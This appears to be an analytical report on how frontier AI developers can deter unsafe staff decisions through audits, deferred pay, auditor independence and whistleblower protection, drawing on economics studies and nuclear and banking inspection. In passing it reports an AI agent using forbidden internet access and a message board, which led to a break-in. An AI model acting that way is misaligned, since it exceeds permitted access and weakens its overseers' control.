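| Duflo and colleagues | Cameras; attendance pay | Only with a model | Untested, but the pay needed some kind of record |
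| Banerjee and colleagues | Attendance checks; penalties | No | Untested; the scheme failed when penalties lapsed |
| Bandiera and co-authors | Freedom from auditors; bonuses | Yes | Yes, where auditors were blocking purchases |
| Khan, Khwaja and Olken | Three kinds of bonus | Yes, but auditing did not vary | Untested |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | Bonuses and fines in an inspection game | Yes | Players chose how much to inspect |
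| Van Veldhuizen | Wages in a bribery game | Yes, for wages | Some monitoring seemed necessary |

None of these studies seems to have compared the cost of achieving the same improvement in conduct through slightly more auditing or slightly more pay. A company needs that comparison to choose the cheapest mix. Duflo and colleagues calculated a 22% saving, but they compared two ways of paying teachers, with the same cameras in both cases.

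### From gauze and attendance to expert judgement

Most employees in the field studies earned modest pay, and some earned very little. A frontier developer's specialists often have large unvested awards, so they probably belong near the top of the invented table, with a big stake and a low audit rate. Suppose one of them would lose $4 million if caught, and an audit detects the fault half the time. Each extra percentage point on the audit rate adds $20,000 to her expected loss. If the company audits 1% of her decisions, raising her stake by $100,000 adds only $500. Such a company should increase its audits before it increases anyone's pay. The stake and the audit rate are both guesses, since no developer publishes an audit rate, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse this conclusion.

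Detection is a bigger obstacle to applying these results. A photograph shows whether a teacher was in school, and anyone can compare two prices for the same gauze, but no such record shows whether a specialist thought hard enough about an alert. An Indonesian trial reported by Arya Gaduh and colleagues in 2021 gives some idea of how much this matters. Part of a teacher's allowance depended on attendance recorded by a camera in some remote schools, and on an overall score from a committee of villagers in others. Pupils learned most in the schools with cameras, even though the villagers' score covered more of what makes a good teacher.

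Pay tied to audits suits decisions that leave a clear record, but tying more pay to those decisions also gives staff more reason to avoid audits. According to *Distortion by Audit*, Chilean officials who switched to direct contracts were avoiding auctions, which involved more than twice as many checks and led to twice as many detected infractions. The officials regarded the consequences of an infraction as severe. A specialist with $4 million at stake would have even more reason to prefer an informal evaluation to a formal one.

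In a study published in 2011, Olivier Armantier and Amadou Boly came closer to testing judgement by hiring people in Burkina Faso to mark exam papers. One paper came with a bribe and a request for a better grade. Higher pay made markers less likely to take the bribe, but those who took it were more inclined to give the better grade. Monitoring also deterred markers, though the researchers couldn't rule out that more intense monitoring weakened some markers' own sense of honesty. Marking exams takes skill, but the researchers could check the marks against right answers, which AI safety decisions often lack.

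Auditing less and raising the stake also makes wrongful findings more painful. In the earlier example, auditors fault 10% of sound decisions. If the company audits half of all decisions, a careful specialist has a 5% chance of losing $500,000 on each one. If it doubles the stake and audits a quarter, deterrence is the same on average, but she has a 2.5% chance of losing $1 million. Most people would find that worse and become more reluctant to make decisions an auditor might dispute. For matters of judgement, a company may therefore do better with frequent audits and small penalties, keeping large penalties for breaches it can prove.

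## What keeps auditors and staff who report problems independent?

An audit deters nobody if the auditor keeps quiet about what she finds. She may do so because she hopes the company will hire her again, or because she likes the people whose work she checks. Staff often notice a problem before any auditor does, but they have even more reason to keep quiet, since the company pays their salaries and holds their unvested shares.

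### When the auditor sides with the staff

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a production engineer who samples the pieces a worker has made and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, she can pay the engineer a flat wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, they both do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain. In the simplest version of the model, the engineer then tells the owner nothing useful, and she would be better off without him.

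The reward for hiding a problem is usually a favour rather than cash. At an AI developer, it might be a job offer or help with the auditor's research. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organisations, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and told managers little. Tirole adds that people who work together for a long time find such deals easier to keep, which may be why organisations use consultants and rotate civil servants between posts.

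To prevent a specialist from bribing the auditor, the company has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the auditor as silence. This is a problem for any company that wants to replace audits with a larger stake, because the larger stake deters the specialist from waiving the test but gives her more reason to bribe the auditor if she does waive it. A specialist who would lose $500,000 if reported might pay the auditor up to that much for silence, while one who would also forfeit $4 million in deferred pay might pay $4.5 million.

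In 1993 Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée modelled a company with a cheap internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an expensive external auditor, who is honest. The owners can do best by using the internal auditor routinely and sending in the external one at random. Suppose silence earns the internal auditor favours worth $100,000, and exposure would end a career worth $1 million to her. If the external auditor always recognises a cover-up, re-auditing 10% of her files is enough to deter her. If he recognises only half of them, he must re-audit 20%. The model assumes that the external auditor is honest, which is harder to assume in frontier AI, where he may want a job at the company he audits.

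The auditor can also agree not to look for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) finds that an employer can ignore such a deal if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Audits of reinforcement learning are expensive, so a developer probably can't ignore such a deal.

### Planted faults

An auditor may also do careless work without any deal, particularly if she rarely finds anything. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that holds the monitor responsible for doing her job, even when it takes effort and nobody else can see what she observes. The employer occasionally asks a worker in secret to break the rules, and pays the monitor for reporting it. She can't tell a planted breach from a real one, so she has to look carefully every time.

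Planting faults in some files gets around the paradox of the inspection game. In the invented case, each audit cost the auditor $10,000, each fault she found earned her $100,000, and she had a 50% chance of detecting a fault when she looked. She therefore had a reason to look only if at least 20% of decisions were unsafe. If the company planted faults in 20% of the files, she would have a reason to look even if every real decision were safe. In a year of 40 audits, she would catch four of the eight planted faults on average and earn $400,000, which just covers the cost of 40 careful audits.

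An AI developer could test its auditors by giving them an invented incident record in which someone dismissed a serious alert. It shouldn't ask anyone to skip a real safety test for this purpose. It should also include difficult cases that staff handled well, and penalise auditors who object to them. Otherwise, an auditor could earn every bonus by objecting to everything. The invented records have to be convincing, and whoever writes them must not tip off the auditor, which may be the hardest part in a small company.

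Planted tests also measure the detection rate, *d*, which can be very low. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the normal system, each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. In 2013 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment with 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, which lasted two years and changed four things:

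- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, so the plant no longer controlled the money.
- Engineers from independent agencies returned to a random sample of the plants, about a fifth, and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the old system and found that 59% exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Auditors there reported that only 7% did, and a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

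Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, and plants cut their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator can shut down a plant or cut off its electricity, so a plant that expected an honest report had good reason to clean up.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives and not from recruiting more honest people. But the experiment can't show which incentive mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the same set of changes. Random assignment may have mattered most, because auditors no longer needed to please a client. Or the auditors may have become honest only because they feared the back-checks. The fixed fee may also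 have paid for proper measurements that some plants had been unwilling to fund. The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the auditors' extra year of experience with the new system.

The regulator later adopted random assignment and preset fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

In a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, the same four researchers doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited some plants, and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because the regulator had some idea which plants were dirtiest. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a company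 with compromised auditors should make them independent before paying for more audits.

An AI developer could copy most of the Gujarat package but would struggle to apply the accuracy bonus. The soot from a chimney can be measured, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether someone was right to dismiss an alert. If the auditor's pay depends on agreeing with the back-checker, she has a reason to predict his opinion instead of giving her own. Back-checks could also cover far too few unsafe decisions to judge anyone's accuracy. If a company audits 40 decisions, 20% of which are unsafe, and back-checks eight, it will re-examine fewer than two unsafe ones on average. Planted files would help with both problems, since the company knows the right answers and can make as many files as it needs.

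### Who chooses and pays AI auditors?

AI developers mostly choose their own assessors and often pay them, much as plants did under Gujarat's old system. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines auditing in nine industries and describes how auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that it will choose them again. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests. It suggests that private auditors under public supervision may be more efficient for auditing governance, which would include most staff decisions. A public body that did this work properly might need hundreds of employees.

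Current bills mostly let developers choose their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under both schemes, developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer who overlooked a danger would lose its own money. This is a clever way to fund honest assessment, but an insurer can't lose more than it has, so it may still give too little attention to catastrophes that would bankrupt it.

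Alternatively, a regulator or a central fund could choose and pay the auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) supports this, along with an oversight board modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors. The board could discipline auditors, make companies change them periodically and forbid them from selling other services to the companies they audit. A fund paid for by all the developers would remove the direct threat of losing a client. Developers could still press for a smaller fund, so a fixed levy would be safer than voluntary contributions. Random assignment would also be less effective than in Gujarat because, with only a few capable assessors, each would expect to audit the same developers again.

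Many of the people who could audit frontier AI developers also own shares in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a lead auditor hold no shares in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. This is a compromise, since a stricter rule might leave nobody to do the audit. But it allows a junior auditor to hold shares worth several times her salary, and she still has a financial interest in the company after disclosing them.

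### Secure jobs, fixed terms and the revolving door

An internal auditor who can lose her job for an unwelcome finding isn't independent. The company could allow only the board to dismiss her, and only for proven misconduct. The head of the GAO, Congress's audit office, has even more protection. He serves a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short, and since he can't be reappointed, he has no reason to please anyone in the hope of a second term.

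But a secure job also protects a lazy auditor. In a model by Marinovic and Szydlowski, a monitor may lose her ability to detect manipulation unless she keeps investing in it, and nobody can directly observe whether she still has it. Reinforcement learning changes so quickly that an auditor who stopped studying it could be out of date within a year. A company could give her strong protection against dismissal for her findings, but regularly plant problems for her to find and replace her if she repeatedly missed them.

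Long service in one place may also make an auditor too friendly. In a 2016 study of almost 17,000 inspections of factories that supply global brands, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors recorded fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before. The factory may have improved since the last visit, or the auditor may have grown sympathetic to its managers. In financial auditing, however, James Myers, Linda Myers and Thomas Omer found in 2003 that companies with long-serving auditors tended to report higher-quality earnings, possibly because those auditors understood the business better.

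Auditors of an AI developer need to know its systems well, so replacing them every year would probably be a mistake. In the US, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must step down after five years, but the audit firm can stay. For evaluators who work inside a developer for a long time, Charnock and colleagues suggest that other members of the same evaluation organisation, who don't work inside the developer, periodically review their findings. That seems less harmful than losing the evaluators' expertise, although the reviewers also depend on the developer's goodwill.

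Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool of people, so an evaluator may see the company she is assessing as her next employer. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit-rating analysts who later joined a company they had rated tended to give it more favourable ratings before they left. But in a 2020 study of ratings of complex debt, Elisabeth Kempf found that analysts who went on to work for investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues. The prospect of a better job can encourage good work if employers want to hire people with a reputation for accuracy.

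A cooling-off period, which temporarily bars an evaluator from joining the developer, may do little to keep her independent. Suppose she could earn an extra $1.5 million a year at the developer for four years. Waiting a year first, at an interest rate of 5%, would reduce the value of that $6 million by less than $300,000. The delay matters more if the developer no longer wants to hire her when it ends. A long ban would be more effective, but it would also discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

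### How often do employees expose wrongdoing?

Employees see more of what happens inside a company than auditors do. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that someone outside top management brought to light, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 7%. The study could count only frauds that came to light. It also left out problems that employees reported internally and the company quietly fixed, so employees may find a larger share than these figures suggest.

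In 82% of the cases where the researchers could identify the employee who reported the problem, that person claimed to have been fired, to have quit under pressure or to have had their responsibilities significantly changed. Employees often gain nothing from making such reports, even though the public benefits a lot.

Under the False Claims Act, an American who reports fraud against the government can get a share of the money it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where companies often sell to the government, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues see this as evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but a 2021 study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos supports the conclusion. After court rulings made these rewards more attractive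 in some parts of the country, employees there filed more lawsuits, and the extra suits did not appear to be mostly meritless.

Rewards under the False Claims Act come from fines and recovered funds, which an AI developer's unsafe decision may never produce. If someone reports that a colleague skipped a test and the company then runs it, there is no loss to recover. The developer would have to pay the reward from its own budget, and someone would have to decide how much preventing a disaster was worth.

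Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo tested rewards for whistleblowing in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants in the role of employees could report a manager whose lawbreaking benefited the company but harmed the public. Rewards made them considerably more likely to report and did not seem to weaken their other motives much. When others could judge the whistleblower, participants reported more if the public understood the harm and less if it didn't. AI staff who report problems may face disapproval from people who don't understand what could have gone wrong.

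### False reports and intimidation

Rewards and protection could also attract false reports. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work has a reason to report something first, since her dismissal would then look like retaliation. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. When employees could get protection just by claiming to suspect misconduct, false reports increased and prosecutors became less willing to investigate. The problem was smaller when protection required some evidence.

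An AI developer can't require strong evidence before staff report a problem, because the first sign of danger may be one strange line in a log. It could give everyone basic protection for reporting honest suspicions, pay rewards only for confirmed reports, and discipline people who knowingly make false ones. It also shouldn't treat a large number of reports as bad news. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined almost two million internal reports at American listed companies and found that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. Staff at the companies with few reports may not have trusted the hotline.

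Anonymity offers limited protection in a small team. If only three people knew about a skipped test and the company investigates the day after a complaint, the manager can infer that one of them probably complained. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this problem for reports that nobody can verify. If the company investigates only after complaints, the wrongdoer can infer from any investigation that somebody complained, and the threat of retaliation stops people from complaining. The company therefore has to investigate some people whom nobody has reported.

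Random audits can protect staff who report problems by hiding which audits follow a complaint. Suppose someone complains in 10 of a company's 100 teams. If the company audits only those 10, their managers know that someone complained. If it also audits 20% of the other teams, it conducts 28 audits, and only 36% of them follow a complaint. A manager who faces an audit can then no longer be sure that anyone reported him. The company loses this protection if it replaces random audits with higher pay and relies on tips.

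Laura Boudreau and colleagues tested a way to protect workers who report harassment, using a phone survey at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. The survey recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the workers said, so a manager could never know that a particular worker had complained. After allowing for the false complaints, the researchers estimated that the method increased reports of threatening behaviour by 45%, and reports of physical harassment by 290% from a very low level. A developer could use the same method to ask its staff whether they had seen a colleague skip a required test.

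### Why punishment hides honest mistakes

Some of the most useful reports come from people who made the mistake themselves, and heavy penalties especially discourage these reports. Suppose a specialist realises that a test she recorded as complete never ran. If the company audits 40% of such decisions and she says nothing, her expected loss is again $100,000. If she would lose the full $500,000 by reporting the mistake, she has a strong reason to stay silent.

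Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that authorities can get people to report themselves without weakening deterrence, if the penalty for self-reporting is just below the expected penalty for staying silent. Here, that means just below $100,000. If the company audits only 1% of decisions, the penalty for reporting herself has to be less than $2,500. At the low audit rates that developers probably have, they might as well forgive honest mistakes completely.

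Aviation largely does this. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines.

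The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the scheme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes lessons from the reports. If the FAA discovers a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

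These conditions roughly separate honest mistakes from deliberate rule-breaking for gain. The scheme doesn't show how common mistakes are, since pilots choose what to report, and nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented. But protection clearly affects how much people report. After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, the number of reports rose from about 15 to 980 in a year, though many of the extra reports were presumably about minor events.

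A scheme like this might have helped before the Hugging Face break-in. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May could have sent a short report without accusing anyone. A neutral body serving all the developers could also have warned the others. As it was, Anthropic searched its transcripts for similar cases only after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Developers would worry about revealing secrets to rivals, so the body would have to remove technical details as well as names.

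Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend similar protection for people who object to a decision. An outside supervisor would know the objectors' identities, but the public would not. They compare this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop work without punishment. They also want reviewers to judge decisions rather than their outcomes. Staff could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not a decision to ignore a warning without giving a written reason. If the on-call responders at OpenAI wrote down their reasons, this would be fairer to them than judging them by what happened two weeks later.

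Outside evaluators could also hear about mistakes, but Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see. OpenAI's rules limiting which employees Apollo may speak to freely make this more likely.

### What the law protects

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
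| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | No retaliation or gagging contracts; large developers need an anonymous internal channel |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | No retaliation; the employer has to prove that a dismissal had another cause |
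| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 | Employees and contractors, including former ones | AI security vulnerabilities and breaches of federal law involving AI | Reinstatement, double back pay, and rights that no contract can remove |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The team that saw an agent using a message board in May would have struggled to claim a risk that large. They would have had a better case if the company had broken its own published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. Breaches of a vague framework are hard to report, which gives staff another reason to want precise ones.

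SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and certain colleagues who can investigate. It doesn't list journalists or embedded evaluators, so an engineer who confides in an outside assessor may have no protection under this law. Most contractors and many engineers are also outside its definition of a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law protects more people, but mainly when they report breaches of the law, and much of what goes wrong at AI developers is legal.

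The company must give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through its internal channel, and must tell its directors about reports at least once a quarter. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports his office receives, which may give the first public figures on how often AI staff report problems.

New York's RAISE Act appears to have no comparable section, so staff there would rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Congress appears not to have passed the federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties. A federal law that overrode state AI rules could remove SB 53's protections without replacing them.

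The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel and normally to respond to a report within three months. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, opened its own anonymous channel in November 2025. But most of the relevant specialists work in the United States, and it isn't clear how much European law would help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

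None of these measures pays a reward for reporting a danger. The SEC does pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties, but only for breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors about a product's safety.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff, particularly at OpenAI, may also doubt that a company will keep its promises to protect them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said he had expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

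The policy penalized criticism more heavily than most companies penalize carelessness. A former employee with $4 million of vested shares risked eight times as much by criticizing the company publicly as the specialist in the invented case risked by waiving a safety test. The specialist would also lose her money only if an auditor caught her, whereas the former employee could not hide public criticism.

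Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI dropped the policy that month, as The Irish Times reported, and told most former employees that it would not enforce their promises. Even if the company never used the clause, the belief that it might could have been enough to silence people.

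In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with their boards, regulators and independent experts. That October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which tells staff about a hotline and their right to go to the authorities. Anthropic also released former employees from agreements not to criticise it, and its 2025 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously. Neither company seems to publish how many reports it receives or what it does about them, so it is hard to judge whether staff trust these channels. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak and two colleagues over their dealings with outside evaluators probably weakened that trust, even if the company had good reason for it.

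This history matters for any plan to make AI staff forfeit deferred pay when they act unsafely. If managers decide who forfeits, they can use that power to punish someone who reports them, and an accusation of mishandling confidential information would be an easy excuse. This is another reason to leave the decision to an independent panel. The company should not be able to take back vested pay unless the panel finds serious misconduct. The panel should also check whether the accused had recently reported a problem, and if so, the company should have to show that it would have brought the case anyway.

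## What would a combined scheme look like, and what would it cost?

A developer that wants to combine audits with deferred pay and protected reporting must first decide how many auditors to hire. American nuclear plants and large banks have long had government inspectors on site, and official figures give a rough idea of what this oversight costs.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and specialists from its regional offices also visit. At a typical two-reactor site, the routine programme took 2,018 hours of direct inspection a year, according to the NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), which proposed cutting this to 1,245 hours.

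The commissioners approved the plan in March 2026, but they kept one team inspection that the staff wanted to drop and made another less frequent (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The first change adds 35 hours a year, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The second saves about 117, so the final figure may be nearer 1,160 hours. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives the total cut as 38%, the figure in the original proposal.

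The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets a rate of $337 an hour, including overheads. At that rate, the old programme cost about $680,000 per site each year, and the proposed one would cost about $420,000. The resident inspectors alone cost more, because NRC rules require plants to pay for all their time on duty. Two inspectors each working 1,800 hours a year would cost about $1.2 million in total. Plants also pay an annual fee of $5.55 million per reactor, but that covers much more than inspection, including research and part of an office move.

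Banking figures are less precise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had 3,138 employees and a budget of $1.387 billion in 2025, and 66% of its staff were examiners (OCC (2026)). That is about $670,000 per examiner, although the budget pays for other work too. Charges on the banks provide about 94% of the agency's funding, according to the U.S. Treasury.

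The trade body ICBA (2023) reported that the agency assigned 31% of its examiners to large banks in 2023. If that share still holds, about 640 examiners now work on them. The Federal Reserve gives each of the largest firms a dedicated team, according to its *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025). Neither agency seems to publish a cost or a current count of examiners for each bank.

Based on these figures, an auditor might cost about $500,000 a year. The average front-line NRC employee does 1,481 hours of direct work a year, which comes to $499,000 at $337 an hour. An AI developer might well have to pay more, given what OpenAI's staff reportedly receive in shares alone.

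The NRC's records are also evidence for keeping a few auditors inside a developer all year rather than occasionally sending in a large team. Over ten years, the NRC's checks on how well plants find and fix their own problems produced 972 findings. Only 12 were of more than very low significance, and none of those came from the team inspection held every two years. They came from daily work and from following up particular issues. However, the commissioners evidently thought the team visits were worth keeping.

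NRC staff justified the cut in inspection hours by pointing to better performance. Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. These are better measures than the number of violations, because a shutdown happens whether or not an inspector is looking. But nobody knows how much inspection contributed to the improvement, and the staff concede that fewer hours could delay spotting early signs of decline. An AI developer has no 25-year record, so it has a much weaker case for starting with light auditing.

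### Nine auditors or one

This example uses an invented developer whose 20 specialists make 1,000 safety-relevant decisions a year. Each audit takes five days, and an auditor works 220 days a year and costs $500,000, so an audit costs about $11,400. As before, a specialist can gain $100,000 by acting unsafely and would lose $500,000 in salary, career and reputation if caught, and auditors notice half of faults. The table uses the audit rates that the deterrence formulas give for different kinds of deferred pay. It assumes staff want 5% a year to compensate for any pay the company newly defers.

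| Arrangement | Audit rate | Auditors | Yearly cost of audits | Yearly cost of deferral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 40% | 9.1 | $4.5m | None | $4.5m |
| Colleagues report 10% of breaches | 22% | 5.1 | $2.5m | None | $2.5m |
| $1m of cash, newly deferred | 13% | 3.0 | $1.5m | $1.0m | $2.5m |
| $4m of shares, already deferred | 7.9% | 1.8 | $0.9m | None | $0.9m |
| $4m of cash, newly deferred | 4.4% | 1.0 | $0.5m | $4.0m | $4.5m |

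Deferring $4 million of cash replaces eight of the nine auditors but saves almost nothing. The deferral costs $200,000 a year for each specialist, or $4 million for 20 specialists, which is about what the company saves on auditors. With 50 specialists, the company would lose $6 million a year overall. Deferring this much pays for itself only if the average specialist makes more than about 50 decisions a year.

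Deferring the first $1 million of pay cuts the number of auditors from nine to three, while deferring another $3 million only cuts it from three to one. A company that wants to defer more pay should therefore probably start with a modest amount.

If staff already have deferred pay, as most AI developers' staff seem to, the company needs only a rule that they forfeit their unvested shares for a proven breach, and an independent panel to apply it. This is by far the cheapest option in the table, even though shares tempt a specialist more than cash does.

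Mistaken findings add a hidden cost. Suppose auditors wrongly fault 1% of the sound decisions they examine. A careful specialist who makes 50 decisions a year would then expect to lose $100,000 a year under audits alone. She would expect to lose the same amount with $4 million of deferred cash, where audits are rarer but each finding costs her nine times as much, and about $177,000 with $4 million of shares. Staff would reasonably want compensation for these expected losses, and compensating 20 people would cost more than the auditors. The panel therefore has to throw out findings that are merely debatable, even if some careless people avoid a penalty as a result.

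All these sums are small for a frontier developer. The most expensive arrangements cost $4.5 million, about three times the average share-based pay of an OpenAI employee. A developer may be unable to hire nine people who can judge these decisions, which is a better reason than cost to limit audits.

### When colleagues report breaches

The second row of the table treats colleagues' reports as extra detection. To deter the specialist, the company needs a 20% chance of catching her. If colleagues report 10% of breaches, auditors have to catch 11% of the remaining 90%. Since auditors notice half of the faults in the decisions they examine, they must examine 22% of decisions.

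This assumes that colleagues are as likely to report a subtle breach as an obvious one. If they report only breaches that an auditor would have spotted anyway, the company has to audit 25% of decisions, which is still a large saving. Whether the company can confirm the reports matters more. If it can confirm only half of them, it has to audit 32% of decisions, which takes about seven auditors. Someone also has to investigate the reports, including the mistaken ones. At five days each, 50 reports a year would occupy one more auditor.

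Nobody knows whether 10% is realistic. The study of American corporate frauds doesn't help much, because it counted only those that came to light. A specialist who works alone at night, or whose whole team wants to launch on Monday, may face no risk of a report, so the company still needs the 40% rate for her. Developers shouldn't cut audits in expectation of reports they haven't yet received.

But with $4 million at stake, even a 10% chance of a confirmed report is more than enough to deter her without any audits. The company would still need some random audits to protect the people who report.

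### Honest errors

The savings so far apply only to auditing for deliberate unsafe choices. Suppose 2% of the developer's decisions, or 20 a year, contain honest errors. At the 40% rate, auditors examine eight of these a year and notice four. At the 4.4% rate, they notice about one every two years. Incentives can replace auditing that deters unsafe choices, but not auditing that catches honest errors. If honest error was the main problem at OpenAI, the cheap schemes in the table would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

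Random audits are an expensive way to find errors, though. Each has a 1% chance of catching one, so the company spends about $1.1 million per error caught. It would do better to audit the decisions where errors are most likely or most dangerous. If half of the 20 errors fall among the 100 riskiest decisions, examining all 100 would take 2.3 auditors and catch five errors, while nine auditors sampling at random would catch four.

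A sensible scheme for this developer might therefore have the following parts:

- Auditors examine all of the 100 riskiest decisions, before anyone acts on them where possible.
- A computer picks 7.9% of the other 900 at random, which is enough to deter staff who already hold $4 million of unvested shares.
- A second auditor repeats a fifth of the audits, and the company plants 20 invented files to test whether auditors notice faults.
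- Staff can report problems in confidence, and only an independent panel can make anyone forfeit pay.

That comes to about 225 audits a year, which would keep five auditors busy and cost $2.6 million. It would catch five or six honest errors, compared with four for the nine auditors, but only if the company can tell in advance which decisions are risky. The auditors should decide which ones are risky, since staff would otherwise have a reason to describe their own decisions as routine.

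Five days per audit is also only an average, and individual audits would vary a lot. Checking whether a responder followed an escalation rule might take a day, while checking whether an evaluation measured what it claimed to could take weeks. Gomez and colleagues think ordinary IT and security auditors have most of the skills needed to check access controls and incident response. The developer could then reserve its rarest experts for the evaluations. Staff also have to answer the auditors' questions, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this may slow or displace other work. At one day per audit, the scheme would take 225 days of specialists' time, equivalent to one full-time person.

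### Letting AI do some of the reading

AI could reduce the cost of each audit by finding records, comparing them with the rules and drafting questions. If it cut an audit from five days to two, the developer could keep the 40% rate with fewer than four auditors and still catch as many honest errors. This would be better value than deferred pay, provided that the detection rate, *d*, stayed the same.

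If *d* falls, the company has to audit more decisions. With *d* at 30% instead of 50%, it would have to audit 67% of them and would need six auditors. At 20%, it would have to audit every decision and would need nine auditors again. So AI that reduces the time per audit by 60% is useful only if it reduces *d* by less than 60%.

Detection could fall if auditors rely on AI agents. In METR's work at OpenAI, AI agents did much of the analysis of the break-in and were often unreliable. A confident but wrong summary is worse than slow reading, because a person has to find the mistake and then redo the work. However, the investigators were in a hurry and the logs were new to them. A permanent team could spend months comparing its AI tools' conclusions with those of people who had examined the same decisions by hand.

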